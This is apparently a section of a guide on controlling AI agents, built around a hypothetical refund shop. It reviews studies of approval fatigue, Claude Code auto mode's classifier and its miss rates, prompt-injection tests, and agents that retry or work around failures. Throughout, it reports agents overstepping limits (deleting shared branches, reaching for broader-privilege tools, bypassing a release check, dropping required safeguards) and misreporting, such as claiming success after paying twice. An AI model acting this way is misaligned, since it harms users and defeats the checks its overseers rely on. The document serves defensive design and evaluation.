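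The two percentages are weaker evidence of fatigue than they seem. If one call in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who reads every prompt and makes no mistakes would still approve 99.9% of them. People also have more reasons to reject a plan than a single call, because a safe plan can still solve the wrong problem. The 97% figure does show that prompts rarely give anyone a reason to refuse, which is probably why people stop reading them.

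By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 62% had at some point either turned prompts off entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

Some approval prompts leave out information that even an attentive user would need to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that script to run.

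Developers who review an agent's code carefully can still be careless about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents and see more approval prompts. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the 61% is a rough guide.

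A long run of approvals is poor evidence that an agent deserves more autonomy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving rather than growing trust. Experienced users also tend to stop approving actions in advance and interrupt the agent instead, so their approvals are even weaker evidence.

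If one in a thousand of the shop's calls were dangerous, a reviewer who spent two minutes on each call would see a dangerous one about once every 33 hours of reviewing, or roughly once per working week. Few people could stay alert through that many safe calls.

### Approving a plan

Reviewing a plan lets a person approve or reject many tool calls in one decision, before any of them run. A plan also describes what the agent intends to do in terms she can compare with what she wanted, which may partly explain why users reject so many plans.

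Approving a plan for each customer email makes little sense. At two minutes per approval, 10,000 plans a month would cost the shop $10,000, and most of the plans for broken kettles would be identical. The shop would do better to approve the broken-kettle plan once and turn it into a fixed workflow.

Approving a whole plan at once suits large, unusual jobs. Suppose the shop learns that a batch of kettles is faulty, and a manager asks the agent to refund the 300 buyers $45 each. The agent lists the orders and the total, $13,500. The manager notices that twelve buyers have already had refunds, removes them and approves the rest. If she had received 300 separate $45 prompts, she would probably have approved them all.

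The plan has to be specific, because the approval covers only what the plan states. "Refund the affected customers" leaves the agent to decide who was affected. Anthropic describes a similar problem in coding, where a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) but didn't mention force-pushing, which overwrites the project's shared history. The shop's plan should name every order and amount, and the refund tool should reject anything not on the list. If a card has expired, the agent should go back to the manager instead of finding its own way to pay.

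### Approving only high-impact actions

An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that the amount of human involvement should match the harm an action could do. An IT agent could free up space on a full disk by itself, but it would need approval before giving anyone access to sensitive data. Some actions would stay outside the agent's authority altogether. The article adds that the reviewer needs enough context, the authority to refuse and a realistic chance to stop the action.

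Under the shop's rule, a person reviews refunds above $100. That is about 200 a month, or seven a day, which leaves the reviewer plenty of time for each one. But the shop worked out that threshold for a reviewer who catches every mistake. If she catches only a share $c$ of them, reviewing a refund of $x$ dollars pays for itself when

$$x > \frac{100}{c}.$$

In the largest study of people approving agents' commands, which Anthropic commissioned, reviewers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If a reviewer approved refunds by reflex and caught bad ones at that rate, the threshold above which her review saves more than it costs would be $735. The refund tool never pays more than $200, so her review would cost more than it saved at every amount the tool allows.

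The shop can measure $c$ by adding ten made-up bad refunds to the reviewer's queue each month, with payment disabled. This costs $10 a month. Ten cases are too few to judge the reviewer by, but after six months the shop would know whether the reviewer catches most mistakes or hardly any.

A list of high-impact actions can also bring back approval prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

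| How permission worked | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model chose which actions to refer to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant set rules in advance for four categories | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The model in the middle row referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so a person had approved every one that ran.

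People did much better here than the 13.6% above, perhaps because they saw only 18 plain-language descriptions. But the two results don't measure quite the same thing, because participants may have been happy with some of the extra actions. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. That group blocked 68% of the other extra actions. Yan also added late participants only to the group that set rules, so assignment wasn't fully random.

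A rule that tells the agent to ask for approval just postpones the decision. If the shop already knows it would always refuse an action, it should write "never" in the rule, as it has for replies that contain another customer's data.

### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. It sorts tool calls into three tiers:

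1. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do calls that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program to run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

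The classifier first runs a fast check that outputs only "block" or "allow", with instructions to block when in doubt. If the check blocks a call, the classifier processes the same input again with instructions to reason carefully, and this second result is final. Only flagged calls therefore need the slower, more expensive reasoning.

In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent finds branches on the shared server that match a pattern and tries to delete them. The classifier should block the deletion because it is hard to undo and the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

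The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow a dangerous action, and the results because they may contain planted instructions. A separate detector scans the results and warns the agent if they appear to contain an injection. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

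A drawback of this design is that if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot check whose job that is.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would block three harmless calls in a row only about once in 15 million sets of three. Three blocks in a row therefore probably mean that the agent keeps trying something dangerous, or that the classifier keeps making the same mistake about something harmless.

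By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never allow, such as sending code or passwords to an outsider. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The block works like a hard constraint only if the classifier, which is itself a model, correctly identifies the action.

### The March 2026 tests

In its March account of the design, Anthropic reported results for the fast check alone and for the complete classifier.

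| Test set | What the test measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check can release a call that the first one flagged, but it can't flag a call that the first one passed. It therefore reduces false positives but increases misses.

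In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Sometimes it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects.

The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test set also includes only overeager actions that somebody noticed, either because an employee refused the action or because someone flagged it afterwards. It leaves out those that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

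Given that figure, Anthropic described auto mode as a large improvement for people who had turned off approval prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

### What those rates would mean for the shop

Suppose that 80 of the shop's 80,000 monthly calls are dangerous, none of them because of an attack, and that Anthropic's rates apply.

| | Dangerous calls let through, out of 80 | Harmless calls blocked, out of 79,920 |
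|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 5 | 6,793 |
| Both checks | 14 | 320 |

With both checks, the classifier blocks 66 dangerous calls and about 320 harmless ones, so more than four-fifths of the blocked calls are harmless. If only 8 calls a month were dangerous, 98% of the blocked calls would be harmless. A clerk reviewing them could easily get into the habit of releasing everything, so approval fatigue would return even though the queue is shorter.

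The second check allows about 6,470 harmless calls that the fast check alone would block, but it also lets through about 8 more dangerous ones. If a clerk examined every blocked call at $1 each, using the fast check alone would cost about $6,500 more a month, or roughly $780 for each extra dangerous call it caught. That is too much to pay to stop a refund of $200 or less, but it might be well worth paying to stop a call that would email the entire customer list. For a few rarely used, dangerous tools, the shop could skip the second check and send every flagged call straight to a person.

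### Paid testers against the classifier

For the study behind the 13.6% figure, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

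They refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers' decisions to those of auto mode's classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it missed. The commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so a tired reviewer behind a classifier adds less protection than you would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

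Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor results. They approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, and about 95% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer working on her company's database might read commands more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger. They were also professional testers with an unfamiliar task, and may have assumed the environment was safe because somebody had built it for a study.

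The 89% is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in these sessions. Clearly dangerous commands are also easier to recognise than the overeager actions in the March test, which grew out of things the user had asked for. The study is good evidence that people miss obvious dangers in a stream of prompts, but weaker evidence that auto mode would do better than a developer who is responsible for the system and sees only a few prompts a day.

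### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated the worst harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

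Users chose the mode for these sessions rather than being assigned one at random. Anthropic recommends reviewing actions by hand for high-stakes changes to live systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks every call when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and they could look worse even if manual review were the safer method.

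Looking only at flagged sessions can also make auto mode seem safer than manual mode when it isn't. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 63 with serious harm, all of which the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3%. If they flagged auto mode sessions more readily, for a total of 2,625, the rate would be 2.4%. These rates match the published figures, but in this example both modes have the same rate of serious harm across all sessions.

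The gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested, so it probably isn't due to where the company set the threshold. But the cause could still be the kind of work, the kind of user or the flagging. Anthropic could settle much of this by randomly assigning willing users to a mode and counting harm across all their sessions.

### Tests against prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests of how well auto mode catches attacks. In one, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, the classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had already shown Anthropic some of those attacks, but auto mode also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set Anthropic never saw.

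Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves stopped almost everything and left the classifier little to catch. Automatic review made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the attack success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with OpenAI's own reviewer. The attacks were originally tuned against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

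Ten runs of the same scenario aren't ten independent tests. By the rule of three, no successes in 72 scenarios shows only that the success rate on similar scenarios is probably below about 4%.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly, but points out that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He is more worried about prompt injection, and wants more independent confirmation before he believes Anthropic has solved it. In the meantime, he prefers to run agents without the data or tools that could cause harm.

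### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, had already tested auto mode in April, without Anthropic's involvement. They wrote 128 requests for common system administration tasks, such as deleting old branches, cancelling jobs or restarting services. The user's aim was clear, but the exact target often wasn't. Each test environment contained items the user had authorized alongside similar ones she hadn't, including other people's. A fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

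The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe ones (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones. It barely raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8%.

These results don't contradict the 17% from March, because the two tests measured different things. Anthropic used real cases in which an agent had gone too far and somebody had noticed. Ji and colleagues created situations in which the right and wrong targets were hard to tell apart, and they warn against comparing the two rates directly.

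Many of the misses also never reached the classifier. In 93 of the 253 cases, the agent edited a file inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check, and 51 of those edits were unsafe. The test environments kept records of jobs and stored items in project files, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an item, it edited the record instead. Anthropic exempts such edits on the grounds that a programmer can review them later, but a later review does little good if the edit has already cancelled a colleague's job.

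The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that reached it. It had no access to earlier tool results, so it often could not tell whether a job belonged to the user or to someone else. It also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it checked. Auto mode was stricter when requests involved live systems instead of less important ones, but it was not much better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones. Its overall miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

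Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, had warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. The independent test measured that weakness, but the result is not very general. The test used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran each request once. A language model judged the actions and agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50. Deleting stored items accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without that job the miss rate falls to 64%. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April, for instance by giving it more information about the state of the user's code.

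A classifier's miss rate therefore depends on the workload as well as the classifier. If half of the shop's 80 dangerous calls came from ambiguous requests and half resembled those in Anthropic's March test, the classifier would miss about 49% of them, letting through 39 dangerous calls each month instead of 14. The shop can lower that number without changing the classifier by having its software ask the customer which order she means before the agent acts.

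Later independent work, including Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, has reported further weaknesses in auto mode.

Caper bases approval on a command's effects. It runs each command in a sandbox, lists what changed, and gives that list to a model that decides whether to keep or undo the changes. In one test, an approving model that saw only the conversation blocked 61.8% of harmless commands. With the list of effects, it blocked 1.0%, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. Caper's developers designed the test themselves, so others still need to repeat the result.

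The shop can't try out a refund and then take it back, but it can show its reviewer the effect in advance. Unlike a tool name and an order number, a description such as "Pay $145 to the card ending 4417, for a mixer delivered nine days ago; this is the customer's third refund since June" gives her something to judge.

### Who should approve what

The person who makes a request isn't always entitled to approve it. A customer gains from her own refund, so asking her to confirm it would be pointless. She should confirm a change to her own delivery address, because she knows where she lives and would suffer from a mistake. If she shares the account with many colleagues, the account's owner should approve the change.

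Staff can have the wrong incentives too. If the shop judges a clerk by how many emails she closes, each refusal counts against her, so someone else should check a sample of her approvals. She also needs real authority to say no, as Infosecurity Magazine stresses, even when the customer is angry or the manager is in a hurry.

The shop can't copy auto mode's classifier unchanged, because that classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user authorized. As in the previous section's designs, the shop has to act as the user, so the classifier should receive the shop's standing instructions and the proposed call, but not the customer's email. Without the email, the classifier can't judge whether a kettle is broken, but it can catch calls that no refund claim should need.

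One possible division of the work, for illustration, is this:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Looking up the sender's own orders | Nobody, because the credential already limits what the agent can see |
| Refunds up to $100, within the daily limit | Ordinary software that checks the order, the price and earlier refunds |
| Refunds above $100 | A clerk who sees the likely effect and the customer's history |
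| Replies the agent writes freely | The classifier, with a clerk looking at whatever it blocks |
| Changing a delivery address | The account's owner, through a link sent to the contact details on file |
| Refunding a whole batch of faulty goods | A manager, who approves a list of orders and amounts |
| Emailing every customer | A manager, and a colleague who reads the message separately |
| Sending one customer's data to another | Nobody may approve it |

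Some companies are stricter about messages. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. The shop can avoid most of the work of reviewing replies by having the agent choose from standard ones and leaving free writing for the cases that need it.

The clerk sees seven large refunds on an ordinary day. If someone sends 100 fraudulent claims for $150 in an afternoon, she sees 107, and she is likely to check them least carefully on the day when most of them are fraudulent, since the testers' refusal rate had fallen to about 5% after 50 prompts. The shop should therefore limit how many refunds one person can approve in a day, perhaps to 30, and hold the rest until a manager has reviewed them together in a list. A hundred similar stories about broken mixers are much easier to spot on one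 page than in separate prompts.

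## Recovering from failures without dropping safeguards

The limits and approvals described so far assume that the tools work, but databases stop responding, payment requests time out, and the software that checks refunds sometimes goes down. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a benchmark, AgentChaos, in which faults in the connection to the model lowered the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by up to 50 percentage points. An agent that retries, switches tools or makes a new plan finishes more tasks, but its second attempt may lack a check that the first one included.

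When one route fails, the shop can let its agent look for another if software outside the model enforces the same conditions on every route. When that software can't verify whether the conditions are met, the agent can sometimes still read data or make a reversible change, but a refund should wait.

### A refund that times out

Suppose the agent refunds a $45 kettle through a payment service that would accept a second refund for the same order.

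1. The agent calls the refund tool, and the payment service pays the customer $45.
2. The network loses the confirmation, so the tool reports a timeout.
3. The agent treats the timeout as a failure and calls the tool again.
4. The service pays another $45, and this time the confirmation arrives.
5. The agent records one refund of $45 and writes to the customer.

The network lost the confirmation of a refund, so the agent retried it and the shop paid twice, for a total of $90. The retry would have been correct if the network had lost the original request instead, but the agent would have received the same timeout message. If 1% of the shop's 2,000 monthly refunds timed out and half of those had already gone through, retrying them all would cost the shop about $500 a month in duplicate refunds.

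A careful agent looks up the customer's refunds before it tries again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works in 25,930 runs with nine recent models, using six simulated services, including billing and email. Li compared each agent's actions with a hidden record of what had taken effect. When only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

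Checking worked much less well when the original request was still on its way. The agent found no sign of the action and sent a second request, and then the first one took effect. The strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs.

Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a known limit on the delay. Suppose an agent always completes a refund whose first request was lost, and does so within time $T$. It can only succeed by sending the request again. Now suppose the first request is merely slow and takes effect after a delay $\delta$. If

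$$\delta > T + \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the time a payment takes to appear in a lookup, the agent sees the same evidence in both cases until it retries. It therefore sends the second request here too, and the customer gets paid twice.

Waiting helps if the payment service guarantees a maximum delay. When every slow request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to the correct result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour raised the figure only to 84%. An email agent can wait longer, so the shop could check again the next morning if the payment service guarantees that no request takes effect after that.

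### Making a retry safe

A better solution is an idempotency key, a label that the shop sends with each payment request. The service makes the payment for each key at most once and returns the original result for any repeat request, so the agent can safely retry until it receives an answer.

When Li allowed keys on every action that needed one, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent left the key off its first request or changed it for the retry. The shop should therefore have ordinary software create the key from the order number and the item. A second refund for the same kettle would then carry the same key whether the agent or a clerk requested it. This would also stop the agent from splitting a $320 refund for a single item into two $160 payments.

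Automatic retries hidden from the agent can also multiply its requests. If the payment software retries each call up to three times, an agent that makes four calls can send 16 requests. Without keys, a $45 refund could become $720 in the worst case. In Li's tests, hidden automatic retries lowered the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

Neither the agent's lookup nor its final report is enough to catch every duplicate. When the strongest models had no way to look up an action, they asked a person in 87% of the runs where the action might already have happened, and duplicated it in 13%. The simulated person always knew whether it had happened, but a real clerk may not. When a lookup existed, the models relied on it even if it was out of date, and the duplicate rate was about 30%. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it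 had completed the task. The shop should therefore compare its own refund records with the payment service's list every day.

### Substitute tools

A failed tool may also lead an agent to use a more powerful one. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could do the job, three with narrow permissions and three with broader ones. The researchers then made the narrow tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors.

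Six of the models used a broader tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of cases. GPT-5.2 did so in about 10%. It chose a broader tool immediately in 5 cases, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. After two tools fail, an agent has some reason to doubt the third, but a dropped connection does not justify using an administrator's tool. Prompt instructions helped only a little once the tools began failing, whereas extra training reduced the problem substantially.

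The shop doesn't have to depend on either, because an agent without a tool for running arbitrary database queries can't switch to one when the order lookup fails.

A fallback can be dangerous even when it seems to do the same job. In an internal case that Anthropic describes, an upload of a report to a company drive failed, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Either route would have given the user a link, but the public site would also have exposed the report to everyone else. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. Anthropic chose this case to show its product working, so it can't be used to estimate how often auto mode fails to block such fallbacks.

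### When the safety check fails

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies failures in the safety checks themselves. An agent might have to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. If the scanner goes down but the upload service still works, the agent may upload the report unscanned. Ma, Li and colleagues call this a workflow security downgrade. An attacker can cause one without planting any instructions, for example by using up the request allowance the scanner shares with other software.

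Researchers tested seven models on 12 kinds of task involving file changes, uploads and database queries. Each task had an explicit safeguard, such as keeping a copy of a file before changing it. The models ran each task with no faults, with faults at random points, and with faults aimed at the safeguard, for a total of 756 runs. The researchers judged the results by what had happened to the files and data, not by the agents' reports.

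Agents dropped a safeguard after a fault in 3.6% of the runs with random faults and 16.5% of those with targeted faults. In 39 of the 50 runs where this happened, the agents still completed the task, so a test that measured only task success would have counted those runs as good results.

Agents skipping safeguards when no fault had been injected was a bigger problem than agents dropping them during recovery. They acted without the required safeguard in 33.5% of runs with no injected faults and 49.4% of runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash kept its safeguards in all 36 targeted runs, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped them from the start in 25 of 36.

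Clearer error messages didn't reliably help. In a further 1,296 runs on four models, the researchers varied the wording of the failure and sometimes supplied digitally signed evidence that a check had not succeeded. In 68 runs, the agent verified that evidence and still went ahead with an unprotected action. Some models dropped safeguards more often when the check failed repeatedly. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 7 of 36 runs when the check failed once, and in 20 of 36 when it failed three times.

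### How ARGUS keeps the conditions in place

ARGUS, the system Ma and colleagues built in response, stores the security conditions separately from the agent's plan. The operator writes a contract listing what must be true before each kind of action takes effect. The agent can't change this contract, even when it replaces its plan.

One part of ARGUS tracks which conditions still lack valid evidence. For action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the outstanding conditions are

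$$U_t = \{\, o \in O(P, a_t, s_t) \mid \text{the evidence } E_t \text{ does not establish } o \text{ in state } s_t \,\},$$

where $P$ is the contract and $O$ gives the conditions that apply. ARGUS ties evidence to the exact file and destination. If the agent edits a report after scanning it, the scan no longer counts. If the scanner fails after the agent has obtained permission to upload, the permission remains valid but the scan is still outstanding.

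The second part tests a new plan before the agent carries it out. For file tasks, ARGUS runs the plan on copies of the files and checks the conditions at each step. A plan that copies a file and then changes it passes, but one that uses the same two tools in the opposite order fails because the copy no longer preserves the original.

The third part rechecks the conditions immediately before each action takes effect. This check covers every registered tool, so the agent can't avoid it by switching from one to another, but it doesn't cover actions taken through unregistered tools.

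The shop could require evidence of the customer's earlier refunds before any new payment. If the shop's refund database stopped working, the agent could get the history from the payment service instead. ARGUS would accept that evidence if the contract recognised it, but would block a payment without any evidence.

### What ARGUS prevented and what it cost

The main test divided 864 runs on four models equally among three setups. The first had no defence. The second, "Block", refused any action whose conditions had not been met and gave only a general message. The third, "Recover", applied the same rules but also told the agent what was missing and how it might proceed. All three setups had the same recovery tools.

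All 97 observed losses of protection occurred when no defence was in place. This does little to show Recover's advantage over Block, because any gate that works as designed should stop an action that lacks the required evidence. The result also covers only conditions that somebody had written down.

The number of tasks completed is more informative. When the safety service failed, GPT-4o mini finished 26% of its tasks under Block and 64% under Recover. DeepSeek Flash's completion rate rose from 78% to 100%. Recover helped Qwen Plus less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro already finished nearly all its tasks under Block. With no defence, V4 Pro completed all 36 tasks but kept the safeguards intact in only 19.

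ARGUS accepted just 23 complete recovery plans in the whole experiment, so most of the improvement probably came from the guidance, not from testing plans in advance. The four models tested didn't include the strongest available in 2026, which may need less help.

Ma and colleagues didn't measure how much time or model usage ARGUS adds. ARGUS tests a recovery plan when the agent proposes it and again before execution, then checks each action separately. These checks must take some time, though few runs used a complete plan. The operator also has to write contracts and connect each new kind of tool. The researchers added a payment tool without changing the central software but still had to write the payment rules.

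Another test covered 112 scripted cases in which permission lapsed between planning and payment. The original design detected the lapse in none of them, while a version that rechecked permission at the last moment blocked all 112. For the shop, a manager's approval at noon shouldn't authorize a refund at three o'clock if she withdrew it at two.

### Giving the agent a safer route

When Anthropic's auto mode gives the agent the reason for blocking a call, it also instructs the agent to look for a safer path and not try to get around the block.

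Under auto mode, a false alarm usually means the agent has to make one extra attempt, and the session continues. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 harmless calls would have about an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors. Ending the session at every false alarm would therefore make long tasks impractical.

A message that gives a reason can also show an overeager agent how to get around the rule, as with the split $320 refund. The message should therefore name the permitted next step, such as passing the whole claim to a clerk. The refund tool must still enforce the limit in case the agent ignores the message. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, an agent's software release failed a check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

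### Matching the response to the action

A system fails closed if it stops when a safety control is unavailable, and fails open if it continues without it. The shop can make this choice separately for each action.

| Action | After a timeout | If the safety check is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Read, such as looking up a parcel | Retry a few times with longer waits, then use an approved substitute | Continue if the information is public, but stop if it is private |
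| Reversible write, such as changing a delivery address | Check the current address, then retry | Continue only if the software has saved the old address and can restore it before a parcel leaves |
| Irreversible write, such as a refund or a reply | Retry with the same key, or pass the case to a person if the service accepts no keys | Stop, and hold the case for the check or a person |

Retrying a read doesn't change any data, but too many retries can overload an already struggling service. According to Anthropic, Claude Code retries temporary failures in requests to its model up to 10 times, with increasing waits. If the waits started at one second and doubled each time, they would total about 17 minutes over ten retries. That delay might be acceptable for an agent answering email but not for one on a phone call.

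Before making a reversible write, the software should save the old value, and refuse the write if it can't. Before automatically undoing the write, it should check that nobody has changed the value since. If a colleague has corrected an address the agent changed, for example, restoring the old address would erase her correction.

Refunds can't be reliably undone. In Li's tests, agents resent irreversible emails and comments without checking in 9.6% of ambiguous failures, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that agents take more care with irreversible actions, so software should distinguish these from reversible ones for them.

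When a case goes to a clerk, the software should stop the agent from working on it and show the clerk every request already sent, including those with unknown results. It should also count an uncertain refund toward the daily limit until someone confirms that it didn't go through. Handling 20 such cases a month, at five minutes each, would cost the shop $50, a tenth of what the duplicate payments would cost.

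### When the safety check causes an outage

Failing closed reduces availability because an outage in any required check can stop the service. If the payment service works 99.9% of the time, a separate refund check works 99.5% of the time, and the two fail independently, refunds are available about 99.4% of the time, and the check causes most of the downtime.

Claude Code denies an action if a server-side safety check produces no verdict, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. The check might have timed out, or a company's own network software might have cut the response short. A network setting can therefore stop harmless work. On Amazon's Bedrock service, a related failure can continue until the customer's account has access to the model that runs the check.

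Anthropic reduces the problem with fallbacks. If the server doesn't review a session, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier, and it can use another model if the usual one is unavailable. Users see a message that auto mode "cannot determine the safety" of the action, which distinguishes an outage from a judgment that the action is dangerous. After an outage message, an agent should wait until the check is available again instead of looking for another way to perform the action.

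For the shop, 0.5% downtime is about 3.6 hours a month, during which roughly ten refunds would arrive. A clerk could review them all for $10. If the agent issued them unchecked at its usual 1% error rate, the expected loss would be $5, less than the cost of review, so ordinary errors alone don't justify failing closed.

An attacker who noticed the outage could send 100 false claims and take up to $5,000 before the daily limit stopped him. If he could also overload the check, failing open would let him turn off the shop's protection whenever he liked. Failing closed would still let him delay refunds, but not collect them.

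The objection is stronger when a delay causes serious harm. Suppose another agent freezes accounts after customers report a theft. If its classifier is down, waiting may let a thief empty the account, while an unnecessary freeze is easy to lift. That agent should freeze the account and have a person review the freeze soon afterwards.

The shop can also avoid some outages by putting simple limits inside the refund tool. The $200 cap, for example, needs no separate service, so it can't go down while the tool is working. During an outage, the agent can still answer general questions and look up parcels while refunds wait. A day-long outage would leave about 67 refunds waiting. One clerk may approve only 30 a day, so the shop needs two more people who can approve refunds, or it has to accept that some customers will wait until the next day.

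## Keeping safety controls within a cost limit

The shop's classifier, refund reviews and spare approvers all cost money, and someone will eventually ask which ones it can drop. Model charges are usually the easiest cost to reduce, because a cheap check can clear most calls and leave only a few for an expensive one. Staff and developer time is harder to cut. If the total is still too high, the shop should give the agent less to do before removing any check, unless tests show that the check catches almost nothing.

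### What the controls cost

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that a fast classifier check costs 0.2 cents, a thorough one costs 4 cents, and a developer costs $60 an hour.

| Cost | What the shop pays for | Monthly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Extra model calls | Checking 80,000 tool calls in two stages | $435 |
| Blocked work | A clerk looks at 386 blocked calls, of which 320 are harmless | $386 |
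| Other staff time | Reviewing 200 large refunds and auditing 200 random ones | $400 |
| Engineering upkeep | Ten hours of updating rules and tests | $600 |
| Delay | Customers wait a few seconds for a check, or overnight for a clerk | No direct charge |

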